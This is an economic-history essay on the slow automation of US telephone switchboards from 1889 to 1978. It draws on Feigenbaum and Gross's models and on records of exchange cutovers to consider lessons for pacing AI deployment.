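# What the slow automation of telephone switchboards implies for pacing AI deployment

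## Telephone operators and the Bell System before the dial

Telephone switching joins one subscriber's line to another's so that two people can talk. At first, operators in the United States did this by hand, plugging cords into a switchboard at the local exchange, the office where subscribers' lines met. In March 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, applied for a patent on a machine that made the connection without an operator. The Bell System, the group of companies that came to run most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators on June 4, 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off the California coast.

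Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, set out to explain why automation took those 90 years when the Bell System seemed well placed to move quickly. It was enormous, could raise capital, manufactured its own equipment, and had engineers who knew automatic switching well. Some accounts date Bell's start even later. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, dates its first fully automated office to December 1921. Conversion was quick at first, with dial service reaching 32 percent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The rest took almost four more decades.

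The episode bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because it is one of the few cases in which a machine took over most of a large, well-defined occupation and historians can follow the process from start to finish. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that the share of working women whose jobs were exposed to the dial was about as large as the share of today's American workforce employed as cashiers or customer service workers, but acknowledges that AI could affect a much larger part of total employment. The telephone companies took a very long time to automate, and the reasons matter to anyone who hopes that AI will enter workplaces at a speed people can adjust to.

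The dial's slow spread could have come from diffusion lag, in which cost and difficulty slow a technology without anyone choosing it, or from pacing, in which a company, a union or a government deliberately delays, sequences or caps a technology that could go faster. If the dial spread slowly because the equipment was expensive and hard to fit into the business, then AI will spread slowly only if it meets obstacles of similar size, which nobody can create on demand. If somebody held back a machine that was ready and would have paid for itself, there is a decision to study and perhaps to copy.

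Some delays are hard to classify as either diffusion lag or pacing. A manager who waits for a cheaper machine has chosen to wait, but not in order to slow the change. During the Second World War the War Production Board deliberately restricted the use of copper, which all but stopped new dial installations, but its decision had nothing to do with operators' jobs. One rough test is to ask whether the company would have converted at once if the machine had been cheap and easy to install, which would indicate a diffusion lag, or would still have waited, which would indicate pacing.

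### How operators connected a call

*Telephone Service* (1921), a guide from the federal Bureau of Standards, describes the routine at a large exchange. Lifting the receiver closed a circuit and lit a small lamp on the switchboard, next to the socket, or jack, for the caller's line. An "A" operator sat in front of the lamp and typically had seventeen pairs of cords on the shelf before her. She pushed the rear plug of one pair into the jack, which put out the lamp. Then she threw a switch that connected her telephone set to the line and took the number.

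Her next step depended on where the other line ended. If it ended at her own switchboard, she could often reach it herself, because large exchanges repeated each line's jack at intervals along the board. She tapped the rim of the jack with the tip of the front plug. A click in her receiver meant the line was busy. If she heard nothing, she pushed the plug in and rang the other telephone.

A call to a line in another exchange required a trunk, which is a line between two exchanges, and a second operator at the far end. The "A" operator pressed a key that connected her to a "B" operator in the other exchange, over a separate wire used only for passing orders, and gave her the number. The "B" operator could see which trunks were idle. She named one, tested the called line, plugged that trunk into the line's jack and rang, while the "A" operator plugged the caller into the near end of the same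 trunk. The "B" operator could not speak to the caller. If the line was busy, she moved the plug to a special jack that sent the caller an interrupted tone and flashed a lamp on the "A" operator's shelf.

Operators also had to disconnect each call by hand. Each of the "A" operator's cords had a lamp that lit when the person at that end hung up. When both lamps were lit, she pulled out her plugs. This lit a lamp in front of the "B" operator, who then pulled hers. For customers who paid by the call, the "A" operator also pressed a key that advanced a counter on their line, and on some calls she tracked the time and wrote out a billing ticket.

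At peak times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000, according to figures that Feigenbaum and Gross take from Erickson's *Typical Women's Jobs in the Telephone Industry* (1947), a bulletin of the federal Women's Bureau. The Bureau of Standards had arrived at much the same pace a generation earlier by measuring labor. Telephone engineers defined one unit as the effort of handling the simplest kind of call, a local one that needed no trunk and no separate charge. An operator of average skill, working in a team of five or more, could handle 230 units an hour, or about one every 16 seconds, and still answer promptly. The standard load for a "B" operator was 245 units, but each of her calls usually counted as only a fraction of a unit, roughly a quarter to a third if she handled Erickson's 800 to 1,000 calls an hour.

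Exchanges used these units to decide how many women to employ. The company estimated the units of work in the busiest hour of the day and divided by the standard load. An exchange with 11,500 units of "A" work in that hour needed 50 "A" operators on duty at once. Giving each woman more work saved wages, but calls overlapped more often and callers waited longer for an answer.

Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers for callers, or stepped in when someone asked for a number that did not exist. Supervisors stood behind the rows of seated operators, helping with awkward calls and keeping discipline. Companies also employed trained observers who could connect themselves to any line and time every step of a call without the operator's knowledge.

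Operators followed a looser routine in small exchanges and, in the early decades, nearly everywhere. Price describes an operator of that period as knowing her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. She would try to track down a person who did not answer, take a message, make wake-up calls, and send for the police or a doctor. Callers judged what a machine could offer against this service. As traffic grew, the company set strict rules about what operators could say to customers, and much of the personal service disappeared.

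### Who the operators were

The first operators were teenage boys, whom customers found rude. The companies soon turned to women, beginning with Emma Nutt in Boston in 1878. Managers thought women more polite, more patient and faster, and could pay them less. By 1910 the job belonged almost entirely to women, most of them young. The census counts that Feigenbaum and Gross compiled for the telephone industry show how fast it grew:

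| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators aged 16 and over | 73,030 | 134,630 | 182,040 |
| Women | 90.1% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 71.8% | 68.5% | 59.2% |
| Married | 7.6% | 11.9% | 22.7% |

Hotels, hospitals and large firms employed other operators at their own switchboards, about 22,800 by 1930. Counts made on other bases are higher. Price gives about 178,000 operators for 1920 and 342,000 for the middle of the century. The two series cannot be combined into one, but in both the occupation grew for years after Strowger's invention.

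In 1920 telephone operators made up roughly 2 percent of working women in the United States and 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women. Operator in the telephone industry was the most common combination of occupation and industry among working women aged 16 to 20. By the early 1920s the Bell System was the country's largest employer, and operators were about half of its workforce.

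Telephone companies chose operators carefully. A 1946 Women's Bureau report, quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, describes the ideal applicant as a high school graduate of 18 or a little older who lived at home or with close relatives, had good eyesight and hearing, a pleasing voice and legible handwriting, was quick at arithmetic, and stayed calm with irritable customers. Apart from the minimum age, most of these requirements seem to have held since 1910. According to *Telephone Operators*, an article in ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history, companies also turned away women with foreign accents and, in the early 1900s, most women under five feet tall, who could not work comfortably at the boards.

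The Bell System also did not hire Black women as operators until after 1940, so they were excluded throughout the period when this was one of the most common first jobs for young American women. The operators who lost work to the dial were therefore mostly white women. Married women faced a weaker barrier, since the general policy was to prefer single applicants but managers often ignored it.

The job paid better than factory work and offered more contact with people. Around 1900 some companies added libraries, free lunches and furnished break rooms to attract women from middle-class families. But the work was exhausting, and internal company memos put turnover at up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators might hire some 400 different women over ten years. Taking turnover into account, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 percent of white, American-born women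 born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. Some women made a career of it, and the rising share of married women in the table suggests that their number was growing.

### The Bell System as a firm

Alexander Graham Bell's backers founded the Bell Telephone Company in 1877 and opened the first exchange a year later in New Haven, Connecticut. From 1899 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the parent of the group. Its roughly two dozen regional operating companies, each with its own territory, owned the exchanges and employed the operators. Western Electric, also part of the group, made the equipment. A single exchange served up to about 10,000 subscribers. A Traffic department ran the switchboards, while other departments maintained the lines, dealt with customers and kept the accounts.

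AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917, but under this structure the managers of each operating company decided whether and when to convert each exchange. Similar places could therefore convert years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a mill town of similar size ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

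Bell's patents protected it from competition for its first 17 years. They expired in 1894, and some 6,000 independent telephone companies opened within three years, many of them in small towns and rural areas that Bell had neglected. By 1907 the independents had about half the market. AT&T fought back by buying some of them and refusing to connect the rest to its long-distance lines, until the Department of Justice intervened. In a 1913 settlement, AT&T agreed to give up its controlling interest in the telegraph company Western Union and to let independents that did not compete with it locally use its long-distance network.

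The settlement left AT&T dominant. In 1921 Congress allowed it to buy competing telephone companies again under federal oversight, and by the early 1930s it served 79 percent of American telephones. It had become a regulated monopoly, with state commissions controlling local rates and a federal commission controlling interstate ones.

### Strowger's switch and the rotary dial

According to industry lore, Strowger invented his switch because the local operator, who was married to a rival undertaker, was sending his customers' calls to her husband. His patent, *Automatic telephone-exchange* (1891), describes a system in which the caller pressed keys. To reach telephone 315, the caller pressed one key three times, the next once and a third five times. The rotary dial came later and did the counting for the caller. The caller put a finger in the hole for a digit, turned the disk to a metal stop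 and let go. As the disk spun back, it interrupted the current on the line once for a 1, twice for a 2, and ten times for a 0, and each interruption moved an electromagnetic switch at the exchange by one step. To call 3562 in an exchange with four-digit numbers, the caller first lifted the receiver, which connected the line to an idle switch called a selector. Dialing 3 raised the selector's contact arm to its third row, where the arm automatically swept sideways until it found a free path to a second selector, which served only numbers beginning with 3. Dialing 5 raised the second selector's arm to its fifth row, where it found a free path to a third switch, called a connector. The exchange had wired the hundred lines whose numbers began with 35 to this connector, in ten rows of ten. Dialing 6 raised the connector's arm six rows, and dialing 2 moved it two places along, to the line for 3562.

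Strowger's company opened its first commercial exchange in La Porte, Indiana, on November 3, 1892. The early customers for automatic equipment were independent telephone companies. In 1910, about 300,000 of the more than 11 million American subscribers could make their own connections.

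## Why automatic switching took from 1889 to 1978

Until 1919 the Bell System kept its operators while some of its competitors installed automatic equipment. Over the next sixty years it converted its own exchanges, quickly in large cities and slowly everywhere else. Feigenbaum and Gross (*Management Science*, 2024) find a different cause for the delay in each period. Before 1919 the machines were not good enough, and so much of the business depended on manual switching that changing the switching alone would have done harm. After 1919 the machines worked, but they paid for themselves only in places above a certain size, and that size took decades to fall.

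### Bell's trials and refusals before 1919

In 1889 Strowger had an idea but not a usable product. MIT Technology Review describes his prototype as a cardboard collar box with 100 pins stuck into it and a pencil for a shaft. The version his company installed at La Porte needed five wires and a ground connection for every telephone, according to *Why the Bell System Opposed the Automatic Dial Telephone, Part I* (Conklin, 2008), an article for telephone collectors. Callers still turned a crank to ring the other person. The dial arrived in 1896, but until 1908 callers had to press a button to ring the other telephone.

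Strowger offered his technology to Bell, which, according to Price, did not reply. Bell's own research picked up around 1900, after one of its operating companies showed interest. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) trace this work using an internal company history in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, an earlier version of their study. A few dozen Bell exchanges bought a 100-line automatic system, and the trials failed. In 1903 engineers developed a 10,000-line system, which neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. A year later AT&T's chief engineer called the future of automatic exchanges at Bell "more or less uncertain."

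Bell's engineers also studied their competitors. In 1904 they tested independent companies' Strowger exchanges in Fall River and New Bedford, Massachusetts, and in Chicago, Dayton and Grand Rapids. They gained more experience when Bell bought independents that already had automatic equipment. But according to Conklin, Bell usually replaced that equipment with manual switchboards, until subscribers protested and some cities, including Los Angeles, refused to approve a purchase unless the dial service stayed.

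Manual switching was improving too. By 1905 it was, according to the company history, "fast, accurate, and dependable" in exchange areas of nearly every size, so automatic switching had to be better than a service that was already good. Bell's engineers also doubted that subscribers could work a complicated system without a trained operator's help.

John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued publicly against the dial in 1910, at a conference of European telephone engineers in Paris. After delegates from Hungary, Austria and Bavaria praised automatic service, Carty told them that Bell had studied it exhaustively and found it "unsuitable for the comprehensive demands of our present service." Conklin lists his reasons, none of which concerned the operators' jobs: the equipment cost too much to buy and maintain, performed below standard, saved less operator labor than its supporters claimed,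 and gave the subscriber work that an operator ought to do.

Carty preferred a semi-automatic system, in which the caller spoke a number to an operator, who entered it into a machine that made the connection. Western Electric began a trial of one at its New York headquarters that November. The design suited a company with millions of telephones already in use, because subscribers could keep their telephones, numbers and habits. But it still needed an operator on every call, which limited how much labor it could save.

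Seven years later AT&T advised its operating companies to adopt automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. It had tried mechanical systems in Newark in 1913 and Wilmington, Delaware, in 1917, and by then the machines could match operators on speed and errors. In a 1917 memorandum to Carty, the AT&T engineer Bancroft Gherardi had compared machines and operators on connection times, accuracy, cost, versatility, customers' opinions and what he called the "labor problem." AT&T's engineers expected the machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

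The labor problem had grown worse in the meantime. According to the company history, in the late 1910s operators' wages were rising sharply, the company struggled to hire and keep enough women, and manual service in large cities was becoming more complex. Price thinks wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the most important of these pressures. Signs of the shortage appear in the April 1920 issue of the company magazine, which carried Gherardi and Charlesworth (1920), *Machine Switching for the Bell System*. The issue's notes from the Cleveland exchanges mention a pay raise, a bonus for regular attendance and rewards for employees who brought in new operators.

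Much of this account rests on AT&T's own history of its switching program, written in 1937 by an employee, W. G. Freeman. A long federal investigation of the company ended that year, so AT&T had good reason to show that it had never neglected automatic switching. The reports of failed trials are believable because they make the company look bad. Freeman's claim that AT&T studied the automatic system almost continuously from 1907 deserves more caution.

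### What had to change along with the switchboard

Switching affected nearly everything else a telephone company did. Subscribers' telephones had no dials. In a large city, a telephone number consisted of an exchange name and four digits, which callers could easily tell an operator but not dial. The "A" operator timed calls and wrote billing tickets, so without her the company needed another way to charge. She also helped confused callers and handled emergencies. Pay telephones, long-distance lines and the private switchboards in hotels and offices all had to work with the new machines.

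Bell could not convert every exchange at once, so subscribers on dial and manual exchanges had to be able to call each other. The historian Kenneth Lipartito, whom Feigenbaum and Gross quote, notes that this required further inventions, including partly mechanical switchboards that connected the two kinds of exchange. Automation also turned much of Bell's spending on operators' wages, its main cost that varied with traffic, into a fixed cost. This mattered because regulators had to approve Bell's prices.

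Feigenbaum and Gross think one small invention, printing letters next to the digits on the dial, may have been indispensable. It let callers dial three characters for the exchange and then the four digits of the subscriber's number. Cities could keep their exchange names, and callers could keep using numbers much like those they knew.

Most earlier economic models of automation treat a job as a set of separate tasks and compare the cost of having a machine or a worker do each one. Feigenbaum and Gross add interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in others. In their model, a single company in a market of size M sells Q = M − aP units at price P, where a measures how strongly customers react to the price. Making each unit takes n activities. Each activity involves its own task, such as billing, and one task shared by all the activities, which in this case is connecting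 calls.

The company can do each task by hand or pay a fixed cost, θ (theta), to automate it. An activity costs 1 to begin with. Automating its own task takes off half of α (alpha), and automating the shared task takes off another half. The activity also becomes cheaper by β (beta) if both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. Beta therefore stands for the value of having parts that fit together. The model adds up the costs of the n activities and multiplies the sum by n, on the assumption that a business with more parts is harder to run. The cost of one unit, c, is then:

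- (1 − β)n² if the company automates nothing
- (1 − α/2)n² if it automates only the shared task
- (1 − α − β)n² if it automates everything

Once the company has chosen its best price, its profit is (M − ac)²/4a, minus what it spent on machines. Take a = 1, n = 2, M = 10, α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, values picked only to show how the model works:

| | Cost per unit | Profit before paying for machines | Profit if θ = 1 | Profit if θ = 3 |
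|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 2.8 | 12.96 | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| Shared task only | 3.2 | 11.56 | 10.56 | 8.56 |
| All tasks | 1.2 | 19.36 | 16.36 | 10.36 |

Automating only the shared task makes the company worse off. It saves 0.2 in each activity, which is half of alpha, but loses the 0.3 that came from having matching technology, so unit costs rise. Even if the machine were free, profit would fall from 12.96 to 11.56. The same holds whenever beta is larger than half of alpha. If beta were 0.1, automating the shared task by itself would raise profit slightly, from 10.24 to 10.56.

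Automating everything keeps the parts matched, but the company has to buy three machines. At a cost of 1 each, they easily pay for themselves. At a cost of 3 each, they do not, and the best choice is to keep doing everything by hand. In this example, the company would convert if the machines cost less than about 2.13 each, or if they still cost 3 but the market grew until M passed 13.25. Until then, the company would be right not to convert, even if a machine could do the operators' work perfectly well.

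Bell similarly used almost no automatic equipment for decades and then changed nearly every part of an exchange together. But nobody has measured beta for a telephone company. Feigenbaum and Gross look for indirect evidence in census records of telephone workers in 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people. After a city's conversion, its telephone companies employed roughly 10 percent more female clerks and 14 percent more electrical engineers, and about 10 percent fewer electricians. The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, from an average of 22. These figures show that the companies reorganized when they converted, but not that the need to reorganize had delayed conversion.

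The model also treats manual equipment as free. That is reasonable for Bell, which already owned its switchboards, but an independent company opening a new exchange had to buy either a switchboard or a machine. The extra cost of the machine was therefore smaller for the independent, which also had fewer old telephones and directories to replace. This may partly explain why newcomers adopted the dial first.

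### Why small places waited

By the 1920s Bell had a working machine and a routine for installing it, so interdependence explains less of the delay over the next sixty years. About 2 percent of Bell's telephones were automatic in 1920, according to Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), a blog post that draws on federal statistics. The share rose about 30 percentage points in the 1920s and another 28 in the 1930s, but the last 40 points took 38 years.

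Feigenbaum and Gross explain the slow spread of automatic switching by the size of local markets. An exchange area with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, one for each pair of subscribers. A thousand subscribers have about half a million possible connections, and 45,000 have more than a billion. If the cost of manual service grows in proportion to the number of possible connections, the saving from a machine grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 100 times as many subscribers as a town would save about 10,000 times as much.

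A machine that saves s on each possible connection therefore saves about sQ²/2 in total in a town with Q subscribers. If conversion costs F, it pays when Q is larger than the square root of 2F/s. For illustration, if conversion costs $50,000 a year and saves a tenth of a cent a year on each possible connection, it pays in places with more than 10,000 subscribers. Lowering the threshold to 5,000 requires four times the saving per connection or a quarter of the cost. Reaching a town of 500 subscribers requires a 400-fold improvement in one or the other. The saving per connection also has a ceiling, because a machine cannot save more than the manual service cost. Once the saving reaches that ceiling, only cheaper equipment or a growing town can help.

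Engineers usually make their largest improvements early, so in Feigenbaum and Gross's formula the machine's advantage rises quickly and then levels off. Large cities cross the threshold for adoption in the first few years, while small towns wait through a long period of slow improvement. The country had many small towns, and 43.5 percent of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940. More than a quarter still did in 1980. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 residents when it finally lost its manual exchange.

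The quadratic rule probably exaggerates the savings, since operators connect actual calls, not possible ones. Labor costs did not grow anything like that fast in the industry's own totals. Between 1902 and 1917 the number of American telephones rose from 2.4 million to 11.7 million, but the number of employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. National averages can hide higher labor costs in the largest cities, where many calls needed a second operator and each operator had more exchange names to learn and more jacks to reach. The number of female employees per million calls did rise from 7.8 to 8.4 between 1917 and 1922, just as Bell committed itself to the dial, but it had fallen to 6.1 by 1937. It seems safer to say only that cost per call rose with city size.

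The order in which cities converted fits an explanation based on size. Bell kept no central list of conversions, so Feigenbaum and Gross had assistants go through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and combined the results with an AT&T list of larger cities. They then compared the date of each city's first conversion with its characteristics in 1910:

| First conversion | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
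|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,820 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,870 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,410 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,140 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,060 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least begun to convert to automatic switching, compared with 79 percent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Population is by far the strongest predictor in a regression that compares cities within the same state. The coefficient implies that a city with twice the adult population was about 9 percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, when the average chance was 11 percent (the paper's text gives the effect as 12.5 percent). Among cities that converted between 1920 and 1940, those with twice the population tended to convert about 1.2 years earlier.

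Population and state together account for only about a quarter of the variation between cities, so local managers' decisions, such as those that put Lawrence 14 years ahead of Lowell, could explain much of the rest. The data also stop in April 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross extend a pattern from earlier decades to the slowest part of the process without testing it directly.

Other figures suggest that the size of the exchange mattered, not the size of the company. Purple Motes calculates that automatic exchanges served about 5,900 telephones on average in 1936, more than twice as many as manual ones. But among companies with over 1,000 telephones and at least some automatic lines in 1939, the share of lines that were automatic was no greater at larger companies than at smaller ones. Much of the cost of upgrading an exchange probably did not depend on how many telephones it served, so a small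 exchange had to spread that cost over fewer customers.

The Depression and the Second World War slowed conversion further. Companies planned few new conversions after 1929 because the number of telephones fell by 6 percent between 1927 and 1932, which relieved the crowded switchboards that had made the dial attractive. Wartime limits on copper then stopped nearly all new installations. Feigenbaum and Gross consider both interruptions too short to explain the delay. Subtracting ten years for both would move the last conversion only to about 1968.

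### Other explanations

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has written on what he calls the switchboard problem, also starts from the growth in possible connections, but applies it to machines as well as operators. He told Price that telephone companies faced "increasing unit costs as the scope of the network increased" and did not fully escape the problem until digital switching arrived in the 1960s. On this view, the early automatic exchange suited small companies best, because it too became more expensive per customer as it grew. That helps explain why independents automated first, but it fits less well with the years after 1920, when the largest cities led.

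The two accounts are compatible if the machines changed in between. A Strowger switch could serve a single small exchange well before any machine could handle a city with dozens of exchanges and lines running between them. Small towns also needed an operator awake all night to answer a handful of calls, and some independents bought automatic equipment because they could not offer manual service around the clock. Bell used automatic systems as a stopgap in markets too small to justify an operator. So the smallest exchanges were sometimes better candidates for a machine than the rule based on possible connections would suggest.

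The independents automated in cities as well as in the countryside. Conklin names Los Angeles, Chicago, San Francisco, Buffalo and Dayton among the cities where larger independents offered dial service in competition with Bell. The 29 cities that Feigenbaum and Gross record as converting before 1920 averaged 38,920 adults, but their newspaper search began in 1917 and missed many earlier conversions.

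Lipartito's 1994 article *When Women Were Switches* makes gender central to the explanation and treats the operators as part of the system's design. Managers had recruited young women, trained them for months to handle overlapping calls, and built the service around their speed and manners. As long as women with few other choices would do this work at wages the company could afford, managers had little reason to look for a replacement. This explanation fits the timing better than a purely technical one, because Bell changed its mind about automatic switching just when wages jumped and recruits ran short.

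Feigenbaum and Gross find no link between a city's conversion to dial and the share of its young women who had jobs, a rough measure of how scarce workers were. This seems to count against labor scarcity as a cause, but a nationwide wage increase could explain why Bell started when it did without affecting which cities went first. They also find that the share of young women working as telephone operators was growing fast in the years before a city converted. Bell was using up its supply of recruits, and an internal memorandum warned in 1930 that continued growth would soon require most of the suitable young women. The company had made that supply small by hiring almost only young, white, American-born women. A wider search would have eased the shortage for some years, so Bell's hiring rules probably led it to adopt the dial sooner.

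Organized labor did not obviously slow the change. In the 2022 version of the study, cities where operators had formed a union chapter were about 10 percentage points more likely to convert by 1940, after controlling for city size. The later version leaves unions out.

The remaining explanation is that Bell could move slowly because it was a monopoly. *Telephomania (2014)* describes two traditions among historians of the early industry, one praising AT&T as inventive and responsible, the other blaming it for holding innovation back. The critics gained official support in 1938, when Paul Walker, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, proposed a report accusing Bell of keeping improvements off the market for years to avoid losses on equipment it already owned. Time's *Faults Found* gives the modern handset, not the dial, as an example of such an improvement. Walker had not let AT&T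 call or cross-examine witnesses, according to the website History of Computer Communications, and the commission's final report in 1939 was milder.

The best evidence of inertia is that Bell removed working automatic equipment from the independents it bought. The machines were already installed and subscribers liked them, so neither cost nor difficulty explains the removal well. Bell may have wanted one kind of equipment across a city, which would fit the model of interdependence, or its engineers may have disliked a rival's invention. Conklin sees some truth in the second explanation but also points to Carty's objections to the automatic system. Whatever its reasons, Bell preferred manual service and was not trying to give anyone time to adjust.

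*Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* argues that competition hurried Bell along, and that without pressure from Automatic Electric, the company that grew out of Strowger's, Bell might have taken decades longer. The timing fits this argument poorly. Competition was fiercest around 1907, when independents had half the market, and Bell responded by advertising its operators. It began converting in 1919, when it had largely won. Feigenbaum and Gross add that competition would have split each city's subscribers between companies, leaving each with less traffic to pay for a machine. They cite a study that found cement plants with more competitors nearby were less likely to install fuel-saving kilns. They also point out that regulation rewarded Bell for investing in equipment, since it could use the expense to justify higher rates.

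Other countries took about as long:

| | First automatic exchange | Last manual exchange | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | 1919 | 1978 | 59 |
| Britain | 1912 | 1976 | 64 |
| Australia | 1912 | 1991 | 79 |

Britain's 1912 exchange at Epsom was a trial, and Bell was running its own in Newark a year later. Britain then installed different systems in Darlington, Dudley and Hereford, and the Hereford system failed. Bell was late compared with the American independents, but not compared with the British or Australian telephone services, and once it started it finished sooner than either.

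This makes it hard to blame the delay on anything peculiar to AT&T, such as its private ownership or the way American states set its rates. Monopoly could still be a cause, because state postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia and had no more reason to hurry than Bell did. The American independents are a better test, since many of them had a rival in the same town and could advertise the dial as an advantage over it. Purple Motes, drawing on Lipartito's work, reports that the independents had about 400,000 automatic lines in 1915, when Bell had none. But they served around a third of the country's telephones, so roughly nine in ten of their lines still went through an operator 23 years after La Porte.

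## How an exchange was converted while calls kept going through

To keep telephones working during the change to automatic switching, the Bell System built the automatic exchange alongside the manual one, ran every subscriber's line to both, tested the new equipment for months, and then moved all the lines in a few minutes at night. Telephone workers called this last step the cutover. A. E. Van Hagan described the whole process in AT&T's *Bell Telephone Quarterly* (1929). He reported that by the end of 1928 Bell had 3.1 million dial telephones, and that cutovers had moved more than 2 million of them from manual service. The rest were presumably new telephones, or came from independent companies that already had automatic equipment.

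Van Hagan wrote for the company's own magazine and named no city. His article describes how a cutover went when everything worked, and judging how typical that was requires other records.

### What the machines had to match

AT&T compared automatic switching with its operators, and the machines matched the operators' speed and accuracy only around 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross mention no numerical target. The Bureau of Standards guide of 1921 treats speed, accuracy, secrecy and uniformity as the marks of good operation, and lists equipment reliability separately from operator reliability. A machine that connected calls faster than an operator might still be a worse choice if it broke down more often.

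Bell introduced new machinery and customer dialing at separate sites, whether or not it planned to. The Newark trial was semi-automatic, so the company could test the machinery without asking the public to learn anything. In Norfolk, in November 1919, subscribers did the dialing, but on Strowger-type machinery, which independent companies had been using for years.

The largest cities needed a different machine from the Strowger exchange, in which each turn of the dial moved a switch directly, so a telephone's number fixed the route of the call. Bell's engineers developed the panel system for cities with many exchanges. *Machine Switching Telephone System for Large Metropolitan Areas* (1923) presented it as a way to make most connections without an operator. In a panel exchange, a device called a sender stored the digits as the caller dialed them and then chose a route, so engineers could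 rearrange the lines between exchanges without changing anybody's number.

Accounts disagree about when Bell's dial service began, probably because Bell used two kinds of equipment. AT&T's *Evolution of the Switchboard* (1965) counts Norfolk, which had a Strowger exchange, as the first. Price's article for the Richmond Fed gives December 1921, which matches the first fully automatic panel exchange, in Omaha. Manhattan followed in 1922.

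In the summer of 1921 the Bureau of Standards still called the panel system practically new, yet expected Bell to introduce it on a very large scale. The first panel exchanges were therefore also trials, conducted on paying subscribers. Feigenbaum and Gross think that Bell learned most by converting exchanges, and that each conversion could use the lessons of earlier ones.

### From the first study to the last test

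A conversion began with a forecast of demand. According to the Bureau of Standards, telephone companies commonly looked at least 20 years ahead because buildings and underground cable ducts were costly to enlarge later. They revised this plan every few years. Van Hagan says engineers ordered only enough switching equipment to cover two years of growth after the exchange opened.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that preparation typically took two to three years, including getting regulators' approval. Van Hagan mentions "a year or two" of work on the job, which probably leaves out the planning and approval. Many conversions needed a new building because the old one had no room for a second exchange. The Arlington Historical Society's *May 1, 1955* describes how the company opened a new exchange and business office along with dial service in Arlington, Massachusetts. When Lewiston and Auburn, Maine,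 converted in December 1947, the project cost $3 million, including a new brick building, according to the Sun Journal. It served nearly 17,000 telephones, so the cost was about $176 for each.

While the builders worked, cable crews laid ducts to the new site and spliced every subscriber's line to a second pair of wires leading there. Each line then ended in two exchanges, though only the old one handled its calls. The cutover could be quick because nobody had to reconnect thousands of lines that night.

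Other crews went from house to house replacing the telephones. They dialed from each new one to check that its signals reached the exchange clearly, and repaired any line that failed. Subscribers could not use the dial until the cutover, so they kept lifting the receiver and speaking to an operator. Hotels and offices with their own switchboards needed new ones that worked with the dial equipment, and often a new arrangement for calls at night.

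Several months before the opening, engineers assigned each line a place in the new exchange, allowing for the number of calls each subscriber usually made and received, and many people had to change numbers as a result. Cities could not always keep their exchange names, because callers would dial the first three letters of the name as a code. Cambridge's University exchange would have become 864 and its Porter exchange 767. A city could not have had both a Porter and a Poplar, because P-O-R and P-O-P use the same three holes. Only eight of the ten holes carried a full set of letters, which left 512 possible codes, many of them useless as the start of a name.

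Cambridge lost both exchange names. The Harvard Crimson's *Telephone Company Will Soon Install Dial System* (1933) reported that three new exchanges would replace them.

The company then had to teach the public to dial. In 1923 its representatives in Brookline, next to Boston, gave lessons in people's homes and sent out flyers. Van Hagan reports that in many places a lesson was finished only when the subscriber had dialed practice calls with an employee watching. Companies also advertised in newspapers, on the radio and in movie theaters. In Nashua, New Hampshire, the telephone company held an open house on dialing as late as 1954, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *When ‘dial’ came to Nashua* (2021). Some subscribers resented having to do the operator's work, and Feigenbaum and Gross note that companies had to make arrangements for those who refused.

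Before the cutover, subscribers received a new directory and a request to keep using the old one until midnight on the day of the change, then destroy it. In one city, a man dialed the operator a minute after midnight to say that he had burned his old directory and torn up the card on his telephone, and to ask whether he could go to bed.

The company fixed the conversion date well in advance, though newspaper reports that Feigenbaum and Gross collected show that it sometimes slipped, usually not by much. Maintenance men trained for several months and the operators who would stay trained for several weeks, while temporary operators helped to keep the old switchboard going. Shortly before the conversion, the staff tested each line from the old switchboard through to the new exchange to make sure that every subscriber was connected to the right place.

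### The night of the cutover

The first cutover in a city usually took place at midnight on a Saturday. Few people called at that hour, and offices were closed on Sunday, which left capacity for residents who wanted to try the dial. The staff had a day to find faults before Monday's business calls. Van Hagan adds that people were unlikely to confuse midnight with any other time.

The work began at noon with the trunks to other exchanges. Engineers had recorded how traffic fell through the afternoon and evening on earlier Saturdays, and used this to calculate how many trunks the old exchange could spare every half hour. Two dispatchers sat side by side, one for the staff who handled calls and one for the staff who handled equipment. When both exchanges had taken the listed trunks out of service, the first dispatcher told the second, who ordered the equipment staff to move them. By eleven o'clock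 they had moved about 90 percent of the trunks without causing a shortage for callers.

Ten minutes before midnight, the operators at the old switchboard broke into every conversation to warn that the change was coming, and they gave new callers the same warning. The cutover ended the conversations still going on at midnight, but the staff had arranged for the new exchange to pick up any interrupted emergency call.

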